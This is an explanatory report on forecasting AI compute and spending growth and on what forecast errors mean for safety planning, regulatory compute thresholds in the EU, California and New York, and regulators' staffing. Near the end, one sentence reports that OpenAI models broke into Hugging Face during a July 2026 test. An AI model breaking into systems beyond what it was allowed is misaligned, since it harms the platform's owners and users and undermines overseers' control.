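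Cheaper inference (running a trained model) can partly make up for slower compute growth. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents has been growing faster than its compute. That estimate is based partly on chip sales, so the growth would probably slow if companies stopped buying newer chips. Epoch AI also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Falling prices make last year's abilities affordable to more people and let a lab run more agents on the same budget, but they help the most capable models improve only if those agents find better algorithms.

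Even people who expect a fast takeoff think compute matters. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration as AI improves itself, by about a year. In their example, a company currently uses 64% of its compute for this research, so the cap would cut research compute by a factor of about 4.3. Compute that grows fourfold a year takes about a year to grow by that factor, so the proportional rule gives nearly the same delay. A spending shortfall would have to be very large to cause as long a delay.

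### Planning for unequal errors

A compute forecast that is too high makes a milestone look nearer than it is. Safety researchers who believe it may drop slow work, such as training newcomers or studying problems that take years, and concentrate on current systems. Whitfill and colleagues forecast a one-month horizon in 2029 on their simple trend and in 2033 if compute growth slows. A five-year project that starts in 2026 would finish in 2031, two years after the first date and two years before the second. A warning that proves premature can also make people less willing to act on the next one.

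If a forecast is too low, the systems arrive before the work is finished, and extra money can recover only some of the lost time. METR faced a version of this problem. It had designed most of its tasks for models expected a year or two later, but by spring 2026 only five of its 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or longer, and it could barely measure the best models. Building new tasks and paying skilled people to attempt them is slow and expensive.

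A simple decision rule shows how unequal costs should affect a plan. Let $T$ be the date of a milestone and $d$ the date by which preparations will be ready. If each year of being ready too early costs $a$ and each year of being late costs $b$, the best date satisfies

$$P(T<d) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If being late is four times as bad as being early, planners should be ready by the date when they see a 20% chance that the milestone will already have been reached. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A planner who thought this analysis only 40% likely to be right, and saw no chance of such AI by then if it was wrong, would still put the probability at about 20% and should aim to be ready by the end of 2027.

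The greater harm from forecasting too late is a reason to prepare early, but not to publish an earlier forecast. If a forecaster moves the date earlier to be safe and the planner then applies the rule above, the plan includes the safety margin twice. Readers also cannot check such a forecast, because they cannot tell how much of it is estimate and how much is caution.

The losses from acting too early or too late also depend on the measure. Longer test tasks keep most of their value if powerful AI arrives three years late, so little is lost by building them early. Stopping a training program on a false alarm could cost a company a great deal, so that decision calls for a much higher probability than 20%. Forecasts also change quickly. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027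 scenario. In November, their group concluded that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. A safety team that canceled its urgent work in February would have had to restart it in November, so work that takes long to rebuild is worth keeping through a slow year.

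## What an error in compute does to regulatory thresholds

Safety teams can revise their plans when a forecast changes, but a compute threshold written into law stays the same until someone amends it. Legislators have used these thresholds to set extra duties for the most powerful AI models. How well a threshold works depends on how fast developers' training compute approaches and passes it.

### The thresholds at the end of 2026

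The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026, still gives that figure. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. It can also add a model below the threshold to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Since August 2, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

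California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model has some duties. But most duties apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains.

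New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It originally combined the $10^{26}$ compute threshold with a test for training costs above $100 million. Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 dropped the cost test and copied California's approach, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### When a developer crosses the line

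If a developer's largest training run uses $C$ operations today and its runs grow by a factor $g$ each year, it reaches a threshold $T$ after

$$t = \frac{\log(T/C)}{\log g}$$

years. A developer at $10^{25}$ reaches $10^{26}$ in about 1.7 years if its training compute grows fourfold a year, and in about 3.3 years if it doubles. An official who expected fourfold growth and got doubling would see the developer arrive 20 months late.

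Misjudging a developer's current training compute does less harm. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If compute grows fourfold a year, an error of that size moves the date a developer crosses the threshold by about seven months.

Developers move toward a compute threshold even with a flat budget, because chips get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $30 million in three years. A statement in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 described the companies above $10^{26}$ operations as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. That description will become less accurate every year, whether or not spending forecasts are correct.

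### Slower investment, larger runs

The formula uses the growth rate of a single developer's training runs, which can differ a lot from growth in total investment. A developer can scale up a run by getting a larger share of the world's chips, putting more of its own chips into the run, or training for longer. If a developer's total compute doubled in a year and its largest run used 20% of its chips instead of 10%, the compute used in that run would grow fourfold.

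The leading labs have far more compute than they need to train a model above the legal thresholds. At 40% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, the 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could perform $10^{26}$ operations in less than two days. In 100 days they could perform about $6 \times 10^{27}$, or 12 times as many as the largest publicly known training run, Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about $5 \times 10^{26}$. No plausible cut in spending would keep such a lab below the thresholds, so an error in the compute forecast matters mainly for developers with less compute.

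Large runs can also stall while investment booms. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI got more from spending its compute on reasoning and experiments. Josh You expected no new pretraining run of that size until 2027.

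Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers will not want to wait much longer for results. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 2.9-fold, and a tenfold increase would take 2.1 years instead of 1.4.

### How many models will pass

More models exceed a fixed compute threshold over time. Epoch AI found that developers had trained only two models with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP as of 2020, but released over 40 in 2023 alone.

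Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed higher thresholds by the end of 2028. They assumed that compute for all AI work would grow 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the 3.4-fold growth that Dean had projected (75%) and the 6.3-fold growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 (25%). They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They assumed that the largest model would take between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, and they divided the rest among smaller models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. They ran a thousand simulations to produce the forecast ranges.

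A pattern in the historical data helps explain Kumar and Manning's results. Models ten times as large received, as a group, roughly ten times as much compute, so every tenfold band of model size held about the same number of models. The forecast has about 15 models per band each year. The largest model's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, or 0.61 of a tenfold band, so about nine more models (15 × 0.61) pass a fixed threshold each year than the year before. Starting from their medians for 2025, this shortcut comes close to their medians for 2028. The same calculation can be used to estimate the counts if compute only doubles each year from 2026.

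| Threshold (FLOP) | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range | Shortcut, fourfold growth | Shortcut, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | 165 | 103–306 | 165 | 138 |
| $10^{26}$ | 81 | 45–148 | 82 | 55 |
| $10^{27}$ | 27 | 9–56 | 30 | 7 |

Halving the growth rate (on a logarithmic scale) cuts the projected number of models above the EU threshold by a sixth, above the US threshold by a third, and above $10^{27}$ by three-quarters. The number above the EU threshold, the lowest of the three, falls least because many of those models already exist.

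For the EU's threshold, even that error is small compared with the width of the 90% range. Much of the uncertainty is about how many companies will train models near the largest size. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different model. It projected 235 models above $10^{26}$ by 2030 if past trends continued, 61 if investment leveled off and only one or two developers kept up, and 528 if investment boomed and spread widely. When Epoch varied one input at a time, the total number of models and how compute was distributed among them affected the projection more than investment did.

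### The forecasts against the count

Kumar and Manning's ranges include every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but they fitted their model to data from those same years, so the years since then are a better test.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, up from 24 at the end of 2024. At that pace there would have been about 42 by December, close to the median forecast of 45, though some of the additions may have been older models that Epoch found late. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that EU officials in April 2026 faced tens of further models in the coming months. The forecast was 32 more models for all of 2026.

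At higher thresholds, fewer models are known than the forecasts implied. Epoch AI's list had two models above $10^{26}$, one of them a speculative estimate, and Grok 4 brings the total to three. Kumar and Manning expected 3 to 11 by the end of 2025, and Epoch's median forecast was 10. Nobody has publicly confirmed a run above $10^{27}$, which is consistent with the forecast of zero to five by the end of 2026. The world's stock of chips grew faster in 2025 than Dean had projected, so a chip shortage does not explain the low count. Labs may have used the extra compute for other purposes or not disclosed their largest runs. Epoch has had little data on closed frontier models since early 2025.

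Even the present count is therefore an estimate. Epoch believed another 22 models were below $10^{25}$ FLOP but could not rule out that they were above it, so the mid-2025 total could be anywhere from 33 to 55. Regulators can count more accurately because developers have to notify them of models that cross the threshold.

### Staff for an uncertain number of models

The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The median forecast is 77 models above $10^{25}$ at the end of 2026, or about two for each member of staff. To keep that ratio until the end of 2028, the unit would need 86 people on the median forecast, 54 at the low end of the range and 159 at the high end. The true workload is smaller, since some of these models are available only outside the EU, but it should grow at a similar rate.

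Hiring too few reviewers is a worse mistake than hiring too many. Suppose an agency expects compute to double each year and hires enough reviewers for the 93 models the shortcut gives for 2026 to 2028. If compute instead quadruples each year, 120 models arrive, and 27 are still waiting for review at the end of 2028, more than half a year's worth of new models. An agency that made the opposite error could use its spare reviewers to examine each model more closely.

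The American laws are less exposed to this problem because they include a revenue test. As training runs of $10^{26}$ operations become routine, the $500 million revenue threshold will determine which developers have the heavier duties, and sales forecasts will matter more to officials than compute forecasts. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and the department can write its own rules.

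### Fixed, relative and scheduled thresholds

France and Germany want a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio have supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission listed a review among its 2026 priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but by April it had not committed to a change.

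Raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ would cut the median count at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, but by the end of 2028 the count would be back up to 81. A tenfold increase in the threshold therefore offsets about two years of growth if compute grows fourfold a year, and about three if it doubles. The Commission has already been considering one revision for more than a year, so a fixed threshold is likely to be out of date for much of the time it is in force.

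Kumar and Manning's alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest model. For example, a regulator might cover every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest model's at the start of each quarter. On their median forecast, this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, and the number would hardly change if compute grew faster or slower than expected. An agency could plan its hiring without a good compute forecast, although the 90% range is still 6 to 35 models a year.

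Under a relative threshold, a single company can raise the threshold for everyone else. If a lab followed today's largest known run with one ten times as large, the threshold would jump from $5 \times 10^{25}$ to $5 \times 10^{26}$. Nearly every other developer would then fall outside the rules, even though their models were exactly as capable as before. Officials would also have to know the size of the largest run, which labs keep secret, and a developer starting to train a model could not be sure whether the finished model would be covered. Whether relative thresholds are better depends, as Kumar and Manning say, on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its lead over others.

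A threshold that rises on a fixed schedule depends more on the forecast than any other design. Suppose a law sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest run and raises it fourfold every year. If compute only doubles each year, the threshold overtakes the largest run after 3.3 years, and the law then covers nobody. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, instead proposes regular reviews by regulators and expert groups. Reviews take longer than a formula, but they can respond to what developers have actually done.

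### Rules that delay the next large run

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the AI industry to slow down, and for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Any rule that restricts large training runs has to define "large", and its effect depends on how fast compute grows.

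Suppose a four-year ban on training runs above $10^{28}$ FLOP begins when the largest run is $5 \times 10^{26}$. If the leading developer's compute grows fourfold a year, it would reach the limit after 2.2 years, and the ban would hold it back for almost two more. If its compute doubles each year, it would need 4.3 years to reach the limit, and the ban would expire before delaying anything. A negotiator who extrapolated fast growth might give up a lot for a ban that never constrained anyone. One who expected slow growth might agree to a much stricter rule than intended.

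A fixed waiting period is simpler to plan for because its length is known in advance. But chips keep arriving during the wait. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that waited a year could follow with a run four times as large as the one it postponed. Evaluators expecting a gradual series of models would face a bigger jump.

### Compute as a first filter

Kumar and Manning follow earlier work in treating compute as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Few defenders of compute thresholds think that the number of operations measures danger. Compute correlates with ability and is easier to measure than other inputs. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pretraining.

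A compute threshold that only selects models for further review can tolerate a poor forecast if the review takes little effort, because catching too many models then adds only a few extra checks. Under the EU AI Act, developers of models above the threshold take on the full set of systemic-risk duties, so including too many models imposes a greater burden. That is the best argument for letting developers rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk.

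The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects to relying on a single compute number, which it regards as a significant departure from technology-neutral regulation. The AI Act began with a technology-neutral definition of AI systems, and lawmakers added compute thresholds for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

More efficient training is a harder problem. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. After three years, a model trained with just under $10^{25}$ FLOP could match one that would have needed between $6 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ at the start. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjusting the threshold to both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because they make smaller runs more dangerous, while cheaper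 hardware is a reason to raise it because more ordinary companies would otherwise end up above it.

Regulatory thresholds also count only the compute used for pretraining and later training, and leave out inference, the compute a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 work through a problem at length before replying, which improves their results without adding to training compute, so Epoch AI cannot infer their training compute from benchmark scores. If labs moved compute from training to inference, fewer models than forecast would cross the thresholds, and an official might wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

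Companies that modify other developers' models could add to the count. Under draft EU guidelines from 2025, a company that used more than a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model would take on a provider's duties, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The AI Office assumed at the time that no such modification existed. But this threshold is also fixed, and a company using a tenth of that compute would reach it in 1.7 years if its compute grew fourfold a year.

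EU law already allows the Commission to consider benchmarks as well as compute, and another study for the Commission, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. The Commission could use such evidence to designate a capable model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, although its small staff would first have to find the model.

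Some risks lie outside any threshold on released models. OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. As Uuk notes, the Act generally exempts testing before release, so a lower threshold would not have settled whether the law applied.

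## Ways to correct a forecast for extrapolation

Officials can sometimes avoid relying on a compute forecast, for example by setting a threshold that moves with the largest model, but chipmakers, lenders and safety teams usually cannot. Forecasting researchers have long studied the problem of extending trends too far. Their preferred remedy works well on most business data, but it would often have made forecasts of AI spending less accurate.

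### Shrinking each further year of growth

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, started from a standard method that splits a series into a current level $\ell$ and a yearly trend $b$. They added a damping factor $\phi$, usually between 0 and 1, so that the forecast $h$ years ahead is

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b_t$$

The forecast is a straight line when $\phi$ is 1 and flat when $\phi$ is 0. For values in between, each year adds less than the one before, and the forecast eventually levels off. Capex grows by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to its logarithm, which damps the growth rate. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) attributes this multiplicative version to a 2003 paper by Taylor.

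Suppose spending has just grown 70% and $\phi$ is 0.8. Growth over the next four years is then 53%, 40%, 31% and 24%, and spending reaches

$$1.7^{\,0.8+0.64+0.512+0.41} \approx 3.5$$

times its starting level. The straight trend gives 8.4 times. The damped version closely resembles the earlier persistence formula with a normal growth rate of zero.

Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on 1,001 series from the first Makridakis forecasting competition, where researchers held back the end of each series to see which method forecast it best. The damped trend missed by 16.2% on average and the straight trend by 18.1%. Damping hardly mattered one period ahead, but 18 periods ahead it cut the average miss from 24.8% to 21.7%.

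Later competitions also favored damping. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) found that the best-fitting damping factor was below 1 in 70% to 84% of the third competition's 3,003 series, depending on how the calculation was started. The Theta method, which won that competition, in effect halves the slope of a straight line through the data. After the fourth competition, which had 100,000 series, *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) put damping trends first on its list of principles.

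Few of those series looked like AI capex. Castle and colleagues could imitate the yearly ones with random series that grew about 3% a year on average. Most yearly series in a subsample of the first competition had strong trends, and damping brought almost no gain there. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, recommends the damped trend as a benchmark for all other methods but warns that it may forecast too low when a trend is strong.

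Damping would have made a forecast of 2026 AI spending less accurate. Vanguard's figures are $154 billion for 2023 and $241 billion for 2024. Continuing that growth rate gives about $590 billion for 2026, while a damping factor of 0.8 gives about $460 billion. The latest estimate is $777 billion, so damping would have raised the error from 24% to 41%. Matching that estimate would have required a factor of about 1.2, which means the growth rate rises every year. Gardner and McKenzie considered factors above 1 too dangerous for automatic forecasting.

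A test from a single starting year is weak evidence, so the table shows results for every starting year since 2021. Each forecast extends only the latest year's growth, whereas the full method would smooth growth over several years. The test uses the $777 billion estimate for 2026.

| Years ahead | Forecasts tested | Average miss, straight trend | Average miss, damped trend (φ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
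| 1 | 5 | 18% | 19% |
| 2 | 4 | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 3 | 49% | 43% |
| 4 | 2 | 30% | 52% |

Damping gave better results only at three years, and only because one forecast made in 2021 came within 3% of the outcome. Forecasts made in 2023, just after spending had fallen, missed the boom and were badly wrong with or without damping.

Analysts had already damped the trend heavily. Their December 2025 consensus for 2026 implies a damping factor of about 0.4, while a factor of 0.8 would have given $644 billion, much closer to the outcome. Today's consensus for 2030 also implies a factor of about 0.4. Gardner's rule of thumb is that below 0.5 a forecaster might as well ignore the trend. Cutting the consensus further would therefore correct for an extrapolation bias that it doesn't show.

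### Looking at similar cases

While damping uses only a series' own past, reference-class forecasting uses the record of similar cases. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the outside view, as opposed to an inside view based on the details of the case. In their best-known example, Kahneman and some colleagues expected to finish writing a school curriculum in about two years, but it took them eight. After they made that estimate, one of them recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years.

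Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of comparable past projects, works out how far their results differed from their forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast to match. For British rail projects, this meant adding 40% to the budget for a 50% chance of staying within the increased budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

The procedure suits a single data center, because many comparable construction projects have been late by known amounts. It is much harder to apply to total AI spending, because the forecast depends heavily on which past case is used. If growth slowed from 70% in the same proportion as growth in American modems did after 1970, it would fall to about 32%, and capex would reach about $2.4 trillion in 2030. If it slowed as growth in electricity sales did after 1973, capex would reach $1.7 trillion. A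 comparison with the fiber boom would suggest that capex will fall below today's level.

Financial measures don't settle which reference class is right for AI investment. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that capex relative to depreciation has passed its dot-com peak, but that the financing does not yet have the features that made the dot-com boom fragile.

Goldman's comparison with earlier technology booms, which suggested up to $700 billion for 2026, was a reference-class forecast, and it beat the consensus. But a forecaster who used the telecom boom's peak as a ceiling would have expected growth to end at about the level the companies are now passing. A sensible forecaster would choose several classes before calculating what each implies, then publish the full range of results.

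### Counting chips and building sites

Physical indicators, such as chip deliveries and construction sites, depend less on investors' excitement than announcements do, but forecasts based on them can still be wrong in the same direction as dollar forecasts. Dean's forecast, based on suppliers' capacity, came within about 10% of Epoch AI's estimate for the stock of chips at the end of 2025, but that stock includes chips from earlier years. Dean expected 9.5 million H100e to be added during 2025, 27% below the roughly 13 million on Epoch's figures. Analysts' dollar forecast for that year was 31% too low. Chip suppliers had planned their expansion around expected demand, so their capacity carried some of the same error.

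Indicators are more useful when they come from separate sources. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power from the electrical capacity of its data centers, then again from its reported $16 billion cloud bill and the likely rent per chip. The two results were broadly similar. Mistakes about power have different causes from mistakes about rents, so this agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two analysts who read the same company guidance.

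Forecasters can also use permits and satellite images to check a company's plans before the deadline. OpenAI forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity has to grow 2.5-fold a year. Since the largest sites take up to two years to build, most of them should be visible by early 2027. If images show far less construction, a forecaster can lower the estimate months before the shortfall appears in company accounts.

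### Forecasting prices and volumes separately

A compute forecast combines growth in spending, recently about 70% a year, with growth in compute per dollar, about 30% a year, and the two trends deserve different treatment. If a forecaster damps spending growth with a factor of 0.8 but lets compute per dollar keep growing at the old rate, companies would buy 10 times as much compute in the fourth year as they do now. If growth in compute per dollar fades at the same rate as spending growth, they would buy only 6.5 times as much, even though spending is the same in both forecasts.

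A price rise caused by a shortage is a better candidate for heavy damping, because it should end when new supply arrives. TrendForce expects spending on AI servers to grow about 90% in 2027. If prices then held steady and only the growth in shipments repeated, spending would grow 36% in 2028. Some of the price rise reflects better chips, so the right forecast for 2028 is probably between 36% and 90%.

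### Giving weight to a funding stop

Gardner and McKenzie (2011) offer another interpretation of damping, in which a trend continues each period with probability $\phi$ and otherwise stops. A damping factor of 0.8 then means a 20% chance each year that growth ends. Starting from 70% growth, there are five possible outcomes after four years, depending on how many years the growth lasts.

| When growth stops | Probability | Spending after four years (today = 1) |
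|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 1.0 |
| Second year | 16% | 1.7 |
| Third year | 13% | 2.9 |
| Fourth year | 10% | 4.9 |
| Later, or never | 41% | 8.4 |

The damped forecast of 3.5 is the geometric average of these outcomes, and their ordinary average is 4.8. Neither is a likely result. A chipmaker deciding how much to build needs to see the separate outcomes, because a single number doesn't show the most likely case or the chance of no growth.

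The 20% is a judgment, but it matches Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of a first failure after $n$ successes at $1/(n+2)$. Growth was fast in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so $n = 3$ and the chance is one in five. The rule ignores all other evidence, such as lenders becoming more cautious, which is a reason to raise the estimate.

Compute would keep growing even if spending fell instead of leveling off, because companies would add better chips to those they already have. The next table assumes that the latest year's purchases make up 60% of installed compute, that a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, and that companies retire no chips.

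| What happens to purchases | Stock of compute after three years (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| Compute bought keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 15.6 |
| Spending stays flat | 4.1 |
| Spending halves at once and stays there | 2.6 |

If a forecaster gave these outcomes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the average would be about 9.6, but there would be an even chance of 4.1 or less. Someone writing AI timelines should carry all three outcomes through the calculation. The probabilities should be what the forecaster actually believes, with no safety margin added.

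### Keeping old forecasts and scoring them

A forecaster's past forecasts show whether it tends to guess too high or too low. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025), published by the research firm CreditSights, put the top five companies' 2026 capex at about $602 billion. According to CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, the firm's estimate was about $620 billion in January and about $750 billion after the companies announced their plans. If the five spend $770 billion, those forecasts were too low by 22%, 19% and 3%. Someone who kept only the last forecast would overestimate how well the firm anticipated the surge, though it did so in part, since its earlier estimates for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were well above the consensus.

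The choice of error measure also affects which forecasts look better. An ordinary percentage error can't exceed 100% for a forecast that is too low, but has no limit for one that is too high. One measure used in the M competitions divides the error by the average of forecast and outcome, which Castle and colleagues note favors forecasts that are too high. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 150 has an error of 40% and a forecast of 50 has an error of 67%. Taking the logarithm of forecast over outcome treats double and half the outcome as equally bad, which is fairer for something that grows this fast.

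Forecasts that come as a range need a different score. The fourth competition used a version of this one, where $L$ and $U$ are the ends of the range, $y$ is the outcome, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 for a 90% range:

$$S = (U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-U,\,0)$$

A lower score is better. If the outcome is $770 billion, a range of $550 billion to $650 billion scores 2,500 because the outcome lies far outside it. A range of $500 billion to $900 billion scores 400, and a range of $100 billion to $2 trillion, which is too wide to be useful, scores 1,900. Forecasters do best by stating how unsure they are. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that most are too sure, partly because people extend the present in a straight line and partly because a confident prediction eases their fear of the unknown.

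Forecasters can also use past errors to correct the next forecast. Castle and colleagues add part of a model's latest error to its next forecast, which helps after a sudden shift. Analysts' consensus for 2024 growth was 36 percentage points too low. Adding all 36 points to their 20% forecast for 2025 gives 56%, against an actual 73%. Adding the 53-point error for 2025 to their 27% forecast for 2026 gives 80%, while company guidance implies 73% to 78%.

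That is much better than the analysts did, but the correction itself extrapolates errors. It would raise the 2027 consensus from about 40% to almost 90%, just after SemiAnalysis found reasons to expect a slowdown. Castle and colleagues guard against this by capping the error and adding only half of it, which would give about 64%.

### Corrections for one, three and ten years

Damping the trend is the wrong correction for a one-year forecast of AI spending. The undamped trend came within 10% of the figures for 2025 and 2026, while analysts' forecasts at the start of each year were about 30% too low. A forecaster should start from company guidance and chip orders, add part of the previous year's forecast error, and check whether enough sites will have power. Prices need a separate forecast even one year ahead, because the cost of memory jumped this year.

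Damping the trend becomes reasonable at a three-year horizon if the forecaster damps volumes and prices separately. Data on construction sites helps forecast the first two years, and the capacity of chip factories limits growth in the third. Over three years, the chance of a funding stop is also large enough to need its own scenario, since a 20% chance each year compounds to 49%.

No version of the trend gives a reliable forecast ten years ahead. Growth of 70% a year over that period would take annual capex from $777 billion to about $157 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Damping avoids that result, but the forecast then depends on the damping factor, which nobody can measure. A factor of 0.8 gives about $5 trillion a year, and a factor of 0.9 gives about $17 trillion.

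Reference classes and economic limits are better guides over ten years. Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI compute, growing their compute fourfold a year would require capex to more than double annually from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A ten-year forecast therefore needs at least one scenario with that speedup and one without it, and a probability for each. It should also give a figure for every year, so that readers can score the 2027 figure in early 2028 instead of waiting until 2037.
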